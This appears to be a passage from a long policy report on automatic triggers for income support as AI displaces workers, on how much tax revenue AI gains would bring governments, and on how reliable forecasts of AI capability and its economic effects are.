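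Chodorow-Reich and colleagues tested an early signal of this kind by simulating 18 versions of extended benefits from 2001 to 2015. After it fired nationally, unemployment rose by at least another percentage point over the next six months in about half of the state cases, and fell in none. Signals based on each state's own rate were much less reliable, partly because statisticians later revise state figures. Adding the early signal also shifted some benefits to periods when jobs were easier to find, since it can fire while unemployment is low. The signal is good at detecting the start of a recession but isn't a good guide to how long people will need help.

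### A slow rise that never fires the rule

In one scenario from Dynan and colleagues, 3 million people are kept out of work, and after a decade unemployment is 1 point higher and participation 1 point lower. If the change is steady, unemployment rises by 0.1 points a year. Its three-month average is then always about 0.1 points above its low of the past year, a fifth of the 0.5 points that Sahm's rule requires. Unemployment would rise from 4 to 5 percent without ever triggering a payment. A steady rise would trigger the rule only if it were five times as fast, adding 5 points in a decade.

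The rule would work better if the layoffs happened close together, as Goldman Sachs expects in the next recession. If unemployment jumped from 4 to 7 percent in a year, the rule would be triggered within months. But once unemployment had stayed at 7 percent for about a year, the low of the past 12 months would also be 7 percent, and the signal would switch off. A trigger that compares this year with last year measures the speed of change, so gradual displacement calls for a trigger that compares current conditions with those on a fixed date.

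Employment among people of working age is a better measure for this purpose, because it counts those who have stopped looking for work:

employment rate = participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

Suppose 84 of every 100 people aged 25 to 54 are working or looking for work, and 4 percent of those 84 are unemployed, so 80.64 have a job. If participation falls to 83 and unemployment rises to 5 percent, 78.85 have a job. The employment rate has fallen by about 1.8 points, while the unemployment rate has risen by only 1 point. Limiting the measure to ages 25 to 54 leaves out most students and pensioners, so an ageing population doesn't set off the trigger.

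The table applies four triggers to two of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, ignoring recessions. In the first, AI displaces 3 million people over a decade and the capital share does not change. In the second, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points and participation falls by 4 over thirty years, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Unemployment starts at 4 percent and the capital share at 40 percent.

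| Trigger | 3 million displaced in a decade | Capital takes all the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment half a point above its low of the past year | Never | Never |
| Unemployment above 5.5 percent for two quarters | Not within the decade | Year 23 |
| Employment at ages 25 to 54 one point below its starting level | Year 6 | Year 6 |
| Capital share two points above its starting level | Never | Year 4 |

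#### The level of unemployment

A trigger based on the level of unemployment is easy to understand, and statisticians revise the national rate very little. But it would respond slowly, and it could rank the milder scenario as the worse one. After ten years, unemployment is 5 percent in the milder scenario and about 4.7 percent in the harsher one, where capital takes all the gain. Even after thirty years, unemployment in the harsher scenario reaches only 6 percent, far below Anthropic's 10 percent threshold for its second tier, although 6 percent of workers have lost their place in the economy. Casar's tax rates would not rise during the milder scenario's decade, because unemployment would only just reach 5 percent.

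A lower threshold would trigger payments sooner but would give many false alarms. American unemployment stayed above 4.5 percent from the spring of 1970 to the spring of 1998, so a programme with that threshold would have run for all 28 years even though AI was not the cause.

#### Employment among people of working age

The employment trigger is met in year 6 in both scenarios. Using a twelve-month average would smooth out survey error but delay the trigger by about half a year. By then roughly 1.7 million of the 3 million people would already be out of work. The trigger uses the same monthly household survey as the unemployment rate, so revisions are small. Recessions would also set it off, and after the 2008 recession, employment at these ages took more than a decade to recover fully. Paying support to people without work would still be justified in a recession, because they need money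 whatever the cause, but the trigger would be misleading as evidence of AI's effects.

It would be safer for Congress to measure changes from an average over several years before the law than from a single starting date. If it measured from the top of a boom, an ordinary slowdown would trigger payments, and if it measured from a recession, AI could displace many people before payments began.

#### The capital share

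Over a decade, the capital share rises from 40 to about 45 percent in the scenario where capital takes the gain, but does not change in the milder one. It therefore would not work as a trigger for paying workers displaced in the milder scenario.

The data are also the least reliable of the three. The government publishes them quarterly, some months late, and revises them for years. The revisions could easily be larger than a two-point threshold. Economists have traced about a third of the measured fall in labour's share from the 1980s to around 2010 to how statisticians divide the income of self-employed people between wages and profit. The share going to profits also tends to rise early in a recovery, when profits come back before wages. The economist Gregory Daco, quoted by Fortune (2026), points out that large companies also captured the first gains from railways and the internet, and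 that in the 1990s wage growth followed.

Dynan and colleagues would start public purchases of stock when the capital share crosses a threshold, but that is probably too late. By year 4 investors would have seen the higher profits and bid up prices, so the stock would give much less insurance than stock bought early. Anthropic likewise argues that investment accounts have to start before disruption is visible, because they take years to grow. A capital-share trigger would make more sense for a tax, because a higher rate on unusually large profits can begin after the profits appear and still collect money.

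#### A threshold for each person

National thresholds respond too slowly to help someone who has just lost a job, which is why unemployment insurance starts with the layoff. Anthropic's proposed payment for basic needs extends the same idea to people whose benefits have run out and to new graduates who have searched for some time without finding work. Anthropic proposes the payment only at about 10 percent unemployment, but nothing in the design requires a national threshold. If AI displaced few people, few would qualify. Lasting benefits may discourage people from taking a job, so the national trigger could instead control how long the payments last, with longer support when jobs are scarce.

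### How payments should stop

Suppose a law adds 26 weeks of benefits while unemployment is at least 6.5 percent. An office worker receiving $750 a week has collected six of the extra weeks when the rate falls to 6.4 percent. Under what Chodorow-Reich and colleagues call a "hard landing", the worker immediately loses the other 20 weeks, worth $15,000, even though the drop may be survey error. A "soft landing" lets the worker keep some or all of those weeks, while new claimants get the shorter period.

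A soft landing is almost certainly better for people who are retraining, because their courses continue even if unemployment falls, but it costs more in the months after the trigger switches off. Adding support in steps also helps. The most gradual design in the simulations added 13 weeks at 5.5 percent unemployment, 26 at 6.5, 39 at 7.5 and 52 at 8.5, so a small change in the rate never removed a whole year of support.

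Payments should stop at a higher employment level than the one that starts them. If they began when employment was one point below its initial level, they could continue until it was within half a point. With a single threshold, small movements in employment could switch the programme on and off several times a year.

None of these designs would end a payment if the jobs never came back. An employment trigger could then run for thirty years, turning a temporary programme into the kind of permanent entitlement that a cautious government should create last. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, after which support should end, from a lasting fall in demand for labour. In the second case, it would base benefits less on each person's old wage and more on a common minimum. But nobody can tell the two cases apart in the first few years. A law could therefore let the trigger run for a fixed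 period, perhaps five years, and then require legislators to vote on whether to continue it and how to pay for it.

### Whether legislatures let triggers operate

Congress has never adopted Sahm's automatic payments. The magazine Reason welcomed this in 2024, arguing that a government with $35 trillion of debt had no money for stimulus cheques. Budget rules are another obstacle, because the Congressional Budget Office compares a proposed law with current law, which contains no future emergency extensions of unemployment benefits. An automatic extension therefore looks like new spending, even though Congress has paid for extensions in every recent recession. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues find that the extra cost of automatic extensions is close to zero compared with what Congress actually did.

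They also find that, for the same total cost, Congress's improvised extensions reached people when jobs were scarcer, on average, than the automatic designs would have. That weakens the argument that legislators always act too late, but the evidence comes from recessions, which everyone notices. A loss of 0.1 points of employment every few months would put much less pressure on Congress to act.

Legislators can also override a trigger, and they seem more willing to do so when it takes money away. Social Security payments have risen automatically with prices since 1975, and Congress has hardly interfered. A 1997 formula for doctors' pay under Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, required cuts whenever spending grew too fast. Congress blocked every cut from 2003 until it repealed the formula in 2015. A trigger that starts income support would therefore probably survive, while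 legislators would face more pressure to override one that ends it or raises taxes.

The Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone service for poorer households, shows that an automatic charge can work for decades. Casar's side of the debate cites it in an article in The American Prospect. Regulators reset the fund's fee on telephone companies every quarter to raise the required sum. As long-distance revenue shrank, the fee rose from less than 6 percent of that revenue in 2000 to more than 35 percent in 2025. An AI tax that aimed at a fixed sum could climb in the same way if competition pushed down the price of AI or companies moved their sales abroad.

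Most of the proposed laws do not include a trigger. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026, mainly about collecting better data and training workers. Better data would at least make any later trigger more reliable, because a threshold depends on accurate figures. The House sent Casar's bill to two committees, according to the record of the U.S. Congress. The choice of trigger also depends partly on a guess about who will receive the income from AI, because a government that expects most of it to go to capital has more reason to track profits than unemployment.

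## How much of the gain from AI would reach governments, and when

Any plan to pay income support early depends on a guess about later tax revenue. A government can borrow with little worry if it expects AI to raise a lot of revenue within a few years, but it has reason to save or wait if it expects most of the gain to go untaxed. The most detailed estimates are for the United States, which is better placed than almost any other country to collect tax on the gain. Even there, the direct increase in revenue looks small.

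### American debt over thirty years

Dynan and colleagues start from the Congressional Budget Office's projection that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. They suppose that AI raises annual growth in total factor productivity, the output businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital, by half a percentage point. They apply the Office's estimates of how revenue, spending and interest rates respond to faster growth, and assume Congress changes no laws.

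Debt then reaches 136 percent of GDP instead of 175. Higher revenue accounts for only 2 points of the 39-point improvement, because tax receipts mostly grow at the same rate as the economy. Another 7 points come from the existing debt shrinking relative to a larger GDP, after allowing for higher interest rates. The remaining 30 come from public spending growing more slowly than GDP.

Social Security, for example, bases an American's first pension payment partly on how much wages have risen, but after that the pension rises only with prices. If AI raised wage growth by half a percentage point a year from 2030, someone retiring in 2050 would get a pension about 10 percent higher as a result, while a woman who had retired in 2030 would get the same pension as she would have without AI. Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year and which includes defence, also falls in the calculation,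 from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056.

Dynan and colleagues warn that this saving may be "partly illusory". Federal revenue, non-defence discretionary spending and the smaller benefit programmes have shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades because Congress has kept adjusting them. If Congress raises pensions and budgets as the country gets richer, most of the 30 points could disappear.

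The result also depends on who receives the extra income, since the government taxes different people and different kinds of income at different rates.

| Extra productivity growth a year | Who receives the extra income | Federal tax on it | Debt in 2056, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 175 |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion | About 21 percent | 136 |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 25.9 percent | 126 |
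| 1 point | The richest fifth, from capital only | 15 percent | 126 |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 25.9 percent | 81 |

If all the gains go to capital, the debt falls by 49 points whether or not the extra growth doubles. It would fall by 94 points if the government could tax the gains like the mixed income of the richest fifth.

The 15 percent rate is a rough estimate. New investments that only just cover their cost are taxed at about 10 percent, because companies can deduct so much. Profits above that level, and income from assets that already exist, are taxed at about 28 percent, which combines the 21 percent corporate tax with a capital gains tax of roughly 9 percent on what is left. The capital gains rate is that low because owners pay only when they sell, and their heirs never pay tax on the rise in value before the owner's death. Dynan and colleagues assume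 that new capital income is split evenly between the two kinds, which gives 19 percent, and reduce this to 15 to allow for evasion. If all of it came from unusually high profits, the same method would give about 22 percent, not far below the rate on mixed income. So the treasury would collect considerably more if a few companies made enormous profits from AI than if competition kept returns ordinary.

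Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the only way out of the debt is to grow out of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?* examines this claim. The economist Justin Wolfers (2026) replies in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* that even the optimists do not forecast enough growth to do that. In the table, debt ends below today's level only in the last row.

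### What the improvement could pay for

A 49-point fall in debt as a share of GDP over thirty years is worth about 1.6 percent of GDP a year if the interest rate matches the growth rate. In today's economy of roughly $32 trillion, that is about $520 billion a year, or $1,500 for each American. If the government spent it all, projected debt would be back at 175 percent of GDP.

The universal payment of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, or about 16 percent of GDP, ten times as much. Even the 94-point improvement would cover only about $3,000 per person. A single person with no income beyond the $15,000 would still be a little under the poverty line, and the average retired worker gets more than one and a half times as much from Social Security. Congress could cut the cost by abolishing other benefits, but Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that this would move money from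 poor households to middle-income ones, and towards people without children or disabilities.

Paying the 3 million displaced workers in the earlier example would add only 5 to 6 points of debt over thirty years. The improvement would cover that even if Congress let most other spending keep up with GDP. The fiscal case against early support is therefore strong for a large universal payment but fairly weak for payments to displaced workers.

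### Revenue in the next ten years

Governments would receive the gains gradually. Reason (2026) estimates that one more percentage point of productivity growth a year would raise revenue by $143 billion in 2028 and $834 billion in 2036. The 2036 amount equals 1.8 percent of GDP, but only about a fifth of the deficit that the magazine expects under current policies.

*How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, Yale Budget Lab, 2026) projects that rapid growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030. The Congressional Budget Office expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026). If AI raises growth only slowly, revenue barely changes. A shift of income towards capital roughly halves the revenue boost from rapid growth (Business Report, *AI could boost the economy, but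 can it help fix America's debt?*).

That shift matters because the government relies heavily on taxing wages. About three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to figures in Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank*. The true share is a little lower, because that figure includes all individual income tax, even tax on dividends and capital gains.

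In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, Price and Suresh (2026), researchers at RAND, simulate an economy where AI replaces all workers and one where it replaces 10 percent. They conclude that federal revenue is highly vulnerable. They consider whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices or only recover their costs.

Federal revenue after automation depends partly on how much the AI company can charge and whether the displaced worker finds another job. Suppose an accountant earns $100,000, from which the federal government collects about $28,000 in payroll and income tax. The employer replaces the accountant with an AI service that costs $20,000 a year to run. If the AI company can charge $100,000, it makes $80,000 in profit and owes about $17,000 in corporate tax. If competition pushes the price down to $20,000 and the employer passes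 the saving on to customers, neither company has any extra profit to tax. If the accountant finds another job at $75,000, the government collects about $19,000 in payroll and income tax from that job.

| Yearly change in federal tax | AI sold at a monopoly price | AI sold at cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant finds no job | Down $11,000 | Down $28,000 |
| Accountant earns $75,000 elsewhere | Up $8,000 | Down $9,000 |

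The right-hand column is too pessimistic over a longer period, because customers who pay less for accounting will spend the savings on something else, which raises other people's taxable income. In the early years, deductions for new equipment can wipe out the AI company's tax bill, so the left-hand column is too optimistic for that period.

ITIF (2026), an American think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology, argues that the worry about AI reducing tax revenue is overblown. In its model, labour's share of income would have to drop from 57 to about 52 percent in one year to push revenue below the previous year's. Over the past 73 years the share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percent a year. Even after such a drop, growth would bring revenue back above its old level by the second year.

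That is a good answer to predictions that revenue will collapse. But a government whose pension and health costs rise every year needs more than last year's revenue, and the comparison leaves out the cost of supporting people whose wages disappeared. Total wages are a better guide to revenue than labour's share of income. In the earlier example of a country that taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, AI reduces revenue only when total wages fall by more than output rises.

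Other costs could grow at the same time. Harris and colleagues include longer lives, which would raise spending on pensions and health care, and an AI arms race, which would raise defence spending. Of the factors they vary, GDP growth has by far the largest effect on the deficit.

### Taxing consumption, then AI systems

If wages became a small part of the economy, governments would eventually need different taxes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe two stages. In the first, AI does most of the work but people still consume what it produces, so governments shift the main tax from labour to consumption. In the second, AI systems also use up a growing part of the output, so governments have to tax the systems directly.

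They calculate the most that a tax on labour could ever raise:

maximum labour-tax revenue, as a share of output = L / (1 + e × L)

If people increase their work by 0.5 percent when take-home pay rises by 1 percent, and labour receives 60 percent of output, taxes on income from work can raise at most 46 percent of output. That maximum falls to 26 percent if labour's share is 30 percent, and to 10 percent if the share is 10 percent. Raising these amounts would take tax rates of 77, 87 and 95 percent, which no democracy is likely to accept. American governments at all levels now collect about 25 percent of GDP from all taxes, so income from work would become too small a base to raise that much well before it disappeared.

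Owners of capital pay a consumption tax when they spend, and in Korinek and Lockwood's model the tax does not discourage saving. They show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. As a rough guide, replacing every American tax would take a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent, and funding the universal payment would take another 24 percent on the same assumptions. A person who spends $62,500 a year would pay back the whole $15,000 through the added 24 percent, and anyone who spends less would come out ahead.

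A tax on spending can raise much of its revenue too late to fund early income support. If an owner makes $10 million from AI shares, spends $1 million and reinvests the rest, a 37.5 percent tax on spending collects $375,000 this year. The government will collect more when the owner or the owner's heirs spend the remainder, which could be decades later. It would have to borrow to use that money sooner.

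Korinek and Lockwood would apply the same principle to new taxes on AI. A tax on tokens makes sense when a household buys an AI service, but a tax on the computers that run it would discourage investment, so they would mostly save that tax for the second stage.

In the second stage, AI systems own the capital and reinvest what they earn. The government then has to decide how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. Suppose AI capital of 100 grows to 120 in a year. A 4 percent tax collects 4.8 and leaves 115.2, while a 20 percent tax collects 24 and leaves 96. If the growth and tax rates stay the same, the 4 percent tax collects more each year from the tenth year on. The best rate rises to about 11 percent if people are less willing to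 wait for future gains and the capital grows by 20 percent a year.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, finds much of this less radical than it sounds. Most rich countries already have value-added taxes, and the American income tax exempts so many kinds of saving that it works rather like a consumption tax for most households. Most countries also tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, although under standard theory ordinary returns should not be taxed. Weinzierl thinks one reason is that these taxes make the economic system seem legitimate, which would matter even more if the owners of AI became extremely rich.

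Weinzierl sees the displacement of workers as the larger problem and doubts that a universal payment would solve it. An alternative is to use the revenue for large wage subsidies, so that people could earn a living from work that the market pays badly. Weinzierl is most troubled by the second stage, when humans no longer control the AI systems, because it's unclear why those systems would let humans tax them.

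The first stage matters much more for a government deciding what to do before 2030. The United States has no national value-added tax, and creating one would take years. Preparing it early carries little risk if the gains from AI are smaller than expected, since Congress could use the revenue to reduce the deficit or other taxes.

### What had arrived by late 2026

So far AI has raised spending much more than productivity. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of that went on imports, which add nothing to American output. Rising share prices have also made people richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total estimated boost to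 GDP to about 0.6 percent.

In an economy of $32 trillion, 0.6 percent is about $190 billion a year. If the government collects the average federal tax rate of 20.6 percent on it, AI is adding about $40 billion a year to revenue, compared with a deficit of $2 trillion. The government also collects more tax when investors sell shares at a profit, but Furman warns that a fall in share prices could take away much of the extra growth too.

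That $40 billion comes from a construction boom, so a government could not treat it as lasting. Lasting revenue depends on productivity, and the evidence that AI is raising it is thin. Furman sees small signs of a gain but calls them debatable. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the recent improvement in productivity probably reflects causes older than generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026, but a productivity measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder grew by only 0.07 percent. The official data may miss some of AI's benefits, however. An IMF article argues that GDP figures count the huge spending on equipment immediately but do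 not capture the gains that spread to other firms.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that investment by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020. This will be the first time their investment exceeds the cash their businesses generate, so they are turning to leases, joint ventures and private loans. Computer equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre. If the same share of the $800 billion went on equipment that the companies could deduct immediately, their tax bills this year would be up to $112 billion lower. Many of the companies that develop AI models still make losses, so they owe little corporate tax now and can deduct those losses from future profits.

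### Countries without a large AI developer

Governments elsewhere are also spending on AI before it raises their revenue. *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove, 2026) reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's studied 106 countries and cautioned against treating AI as an "immediate fiscal windfall". China's state grid companies plan to spend 5 trillion yuan, or 4 percent of GDP, on expansion for AI and data centres. Qatar's sovereign fund has announced a $20 billion project worth 9 percent of GDP, and a new South Korean fund will invest 5.7 percent of GDP over five years, mostly in AI, chips and other technology. Moody's warns that lost taxes on labour could outweigh gains in other revenue.

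A country that only buys AI from abroad has a harder problem, because the developer's profits are taxable in another country. Suppose a firm there replaces 100 clerks, who together earn $4 million a year, with a foreign AI service that costs $3 million a year. If the government took 30 percent of the clerks' wages in tax, it loses $1.2 million. If it taxes the firm's extra $1 million of profit at 25 percent, it collects $250,000. If the service costs only $500,000, the extra profit is $3.5 million and the government collects $875,000.

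Countries that buy AI should therefore want it to be cheap, whereas the American treasury might collect more if it were expensive. Even if AI is cheap, the government in this example doesn't recover all the lost tax unless some of the clerks find work. A value-added tax would help recover revenue on services that households buy, but not here, because firms can normally reclaim it.

Governments could improve tax administration with digital tools and collect more of the tax they are already owed, no matter who owns AI. Moody's cites IMF data suggesting that this could bring in up to 1.3 percent of GDP in countries with weak enforcement. That money could arrive sooner than revenue from any tax on AI profits, and governments could collect it even if AI did little for growth.

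### Why borrowing may cost more before the gain comes

Faster growth tends to raise interest rates because companies want to borrow more when investment pays better, and households that expect to be richer save less. Dynan and colleagues calculate that in the scenario where productivity grows half a point faster, debt after thirty years would be 12 percent of GDP lower if rates did not rise at all than if they did. They note that foreign investors attracted by AI might hold rates down, while investment in computers and power stations might push them up. That investment is large enough to matter, as Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to average 3.6 percent of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032.

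The Trump administration instead projects growth of 3 percent a year together with lower interest rates, which helps it forecast that the deficit will halve over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). Such growth could coincide with lower rates if foreign savings poured in, but that is not the usual result of an investment boom.

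A government that borrows before the gain arrives runs the risk that interest rates will rise before productivity does. Companies are already competing for money and workers, and Furman expects the central bank to raise rates in response to the extra demand, since the economy is near full employment and inflation is above target.

At a real rate of 3 percent, the cautious government in the earlier example ended up paying 0.48 percent of GDP a year in interest. At 4 percent, it would pay 0.67 percent. If the same government already had debt equal to its GDP, as the United States does, the extra point would eventually add 1 percent of GDP a year to the interest on that older debt. The existing debt is therefore the bigger risk, and the government would face that risk even if it borrowed nothing for displaced workers.

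In *The AI Bubble and Government Debt*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argues that AI is no reason to worry about debt, whether it is a bubble or about to transform the economy. This is partly right, because companies borrow less and interest rates usually fall in a slump, while in a boom the economy grows faster than its debt. The argument is weaker if AI keeps investment and interest rates high for ten years before it raises productivity, or if it transforms the economy but most of the income goes to lightly taxed capital.

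### Evidence that would settle the question

Productivity data are slow to show a gain from AI. If productivity growth normally varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year, economists need roughly nine years of data to tell a one-point increase in growth from chance, and 36 years for a half-point increase. A government that has to pay displaced workers before then needs indicators that respond faster.

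Total wages after inflation would be one of the best indicators of AI's effect on government revenue. Employers report pay to the government every quarter, and a fall in the total while GDP grew would be strong evidence that AI was eroding the tax base. The gap between what AI companies charge and what it costs them to run their services would help show whether profits were large enough to tax. Corporate tax receipts will be more informative once the early losses and deductions run out, particularly if data-centre spending slows. Interest rates also matter, because borrowing against future revenue would be much riskier if the real rate stayed above the growth rate.

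Of the 39 points, 30 depend on whether Congress will let pensions and public services fall behind the rest of the economy, and no data about AI can settle that. An early test is likely in 2032, when the fund that pays Social Security pensions is due to run out, according to Fortune (2026). Congress will then have to cut pensions, raise taxes or borrow more.

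## Whether forecasts of AI are good enough to schedule spending

A government that spends before the gain from AI arrives must guess when it will arrive and how large it will be. That guess combines three forecasts that people often confuse: what AI will be able to do, how fast employers will adopt it, and what will then happen to jobs and pay. Suppose that by 2028 an AI system can settle insurance claims as well as a trained clerk. An insurer might not install it until 2031, when its old software contract ends and its regulator approves the change. It might then lay off its clerks, move them to other work, or cut its prices and need as many clerks as before. A forecaster who was right about 2028 could still be wrong about the clerks and the tax they pay. Hinton made this mistake in his warning to radiologists, when he inferred how many of them hospitals would need directly from what AI could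 do.

### What AI can do

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their capability by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. It may finish those tasks in minutes, and it may fail at some much shorter ones.

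In March 2025 the best models had a 50 percent horizon of about an hour, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) found that this horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Even a one-year forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. At the recent pace, 27 hours would become about 270 after another year, or nearly seven working weeks, but at the old pace it would become only about 90.

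The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons themselves changed much more. If METR had misjudged the human times by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62.

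*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Software tasks with checkable answers are a small part of cognitive work. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, covers a wider range. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, about twice the scores of its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is a very fast rise, but a client would still have to redo about six in ten projects.

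### Performance outside the benchmarks

Employers need a model to succeed far more often than half the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80 percent success, the projected horizon, or length of task a model can complete, was 33 times longer than OpenAI measured for the same model in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's figure. Naam's figures imply that the models could reach that success rate on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

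Critics objected that Naam's conversion from benchmarks may not be the best measure, that staff may assign some impossible tasks, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. These objections probably explain part of the 33-fold gap, but much of it remains unexplained. The models are also improving at real work. OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March.

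Progress also looks slower where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers during training, and warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. A claims clerk's job includes both kinds of task, such as checking a policy number, which is easy to verify, and deciding whether a customer is lying, which often isn't.

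### The survey of economists and other forecasters

The most careful evidence on economic effects comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average. Fewer than 150 of the 4,866 invited experts finished, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for these differences changed the results little.

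The survey separated beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. Respondents first gave the chance that each of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030:

- Slow: AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

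A capability counted only if AI matched people on cost and reliability. Respondents forecast growth and employment both overall and under each scenario. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth for 2045 to 2049, in percent. The range runs from the typical respondent's low estimate to the typical high estimate.

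| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Range if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| AI company and policy staff | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 to 9.3 |
| General public | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.5 to 7.1 |

The economists expect the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. They attribute about half of that fall to AI, a large loss of around 10 million jobs spread over 25 years.

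The respondents may have been too cautious about capability. In late 2026, METR found that models succeeded half the time on checkable tasks that take people up to 27 hours. This exceeds the slow scenario's standard for software in 2030, although current models may not yet match people on reliability. Correcting this would have a limited effect on the economists' growth forecast, because the median respondent would raise it by only about one percentage point a year even if certain of rapid progress.

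Karger and colleagues also found in their survey that most of the disagreement among experts was about what very capable AI would do to the economy. This is evidence against Cunningham's earlier argument that forecasters mostly disagree about how good AI will become and would agree about the economy if they settled that.

### Who is forecasting what

Some of the most striking predictions of automation concern AI research, not the economy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement,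 in which AI improves AI without human help, less than a year away.

The researcher Tom Davidson drew a more limited conclusion from the same evidence. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he previously did, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back. Neither forecast includes a date for layoffs at an insurer. Dario Amodei did forecast unemployment, suggesting in 2025 that AI could push it to between 10 and 20 percent within five years.

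Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They point to medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and Narayanan set out the wider view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. Kapoor and colleagues also test whether AI agents can do open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the first papers the agents produced.

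Their argument is persuasive for work that depends on trials, licences or hospital procedures. It is weaker for tasks that companies already outsource, such as translation or customer support, because a company can change supplier within months. An AI that could reorganise a firm's records and software by itself would also remove some of the delay.

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary just as widely. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the near term, and an OECD study that expects it to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to AI. Over ten years, the first estimate would make the economy less than 1 percent larger, and the second up to 14 percent larger. The estimates use different measures of productivity, but that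 explains only a small part of the gap.

### How the disagreement changes the budget

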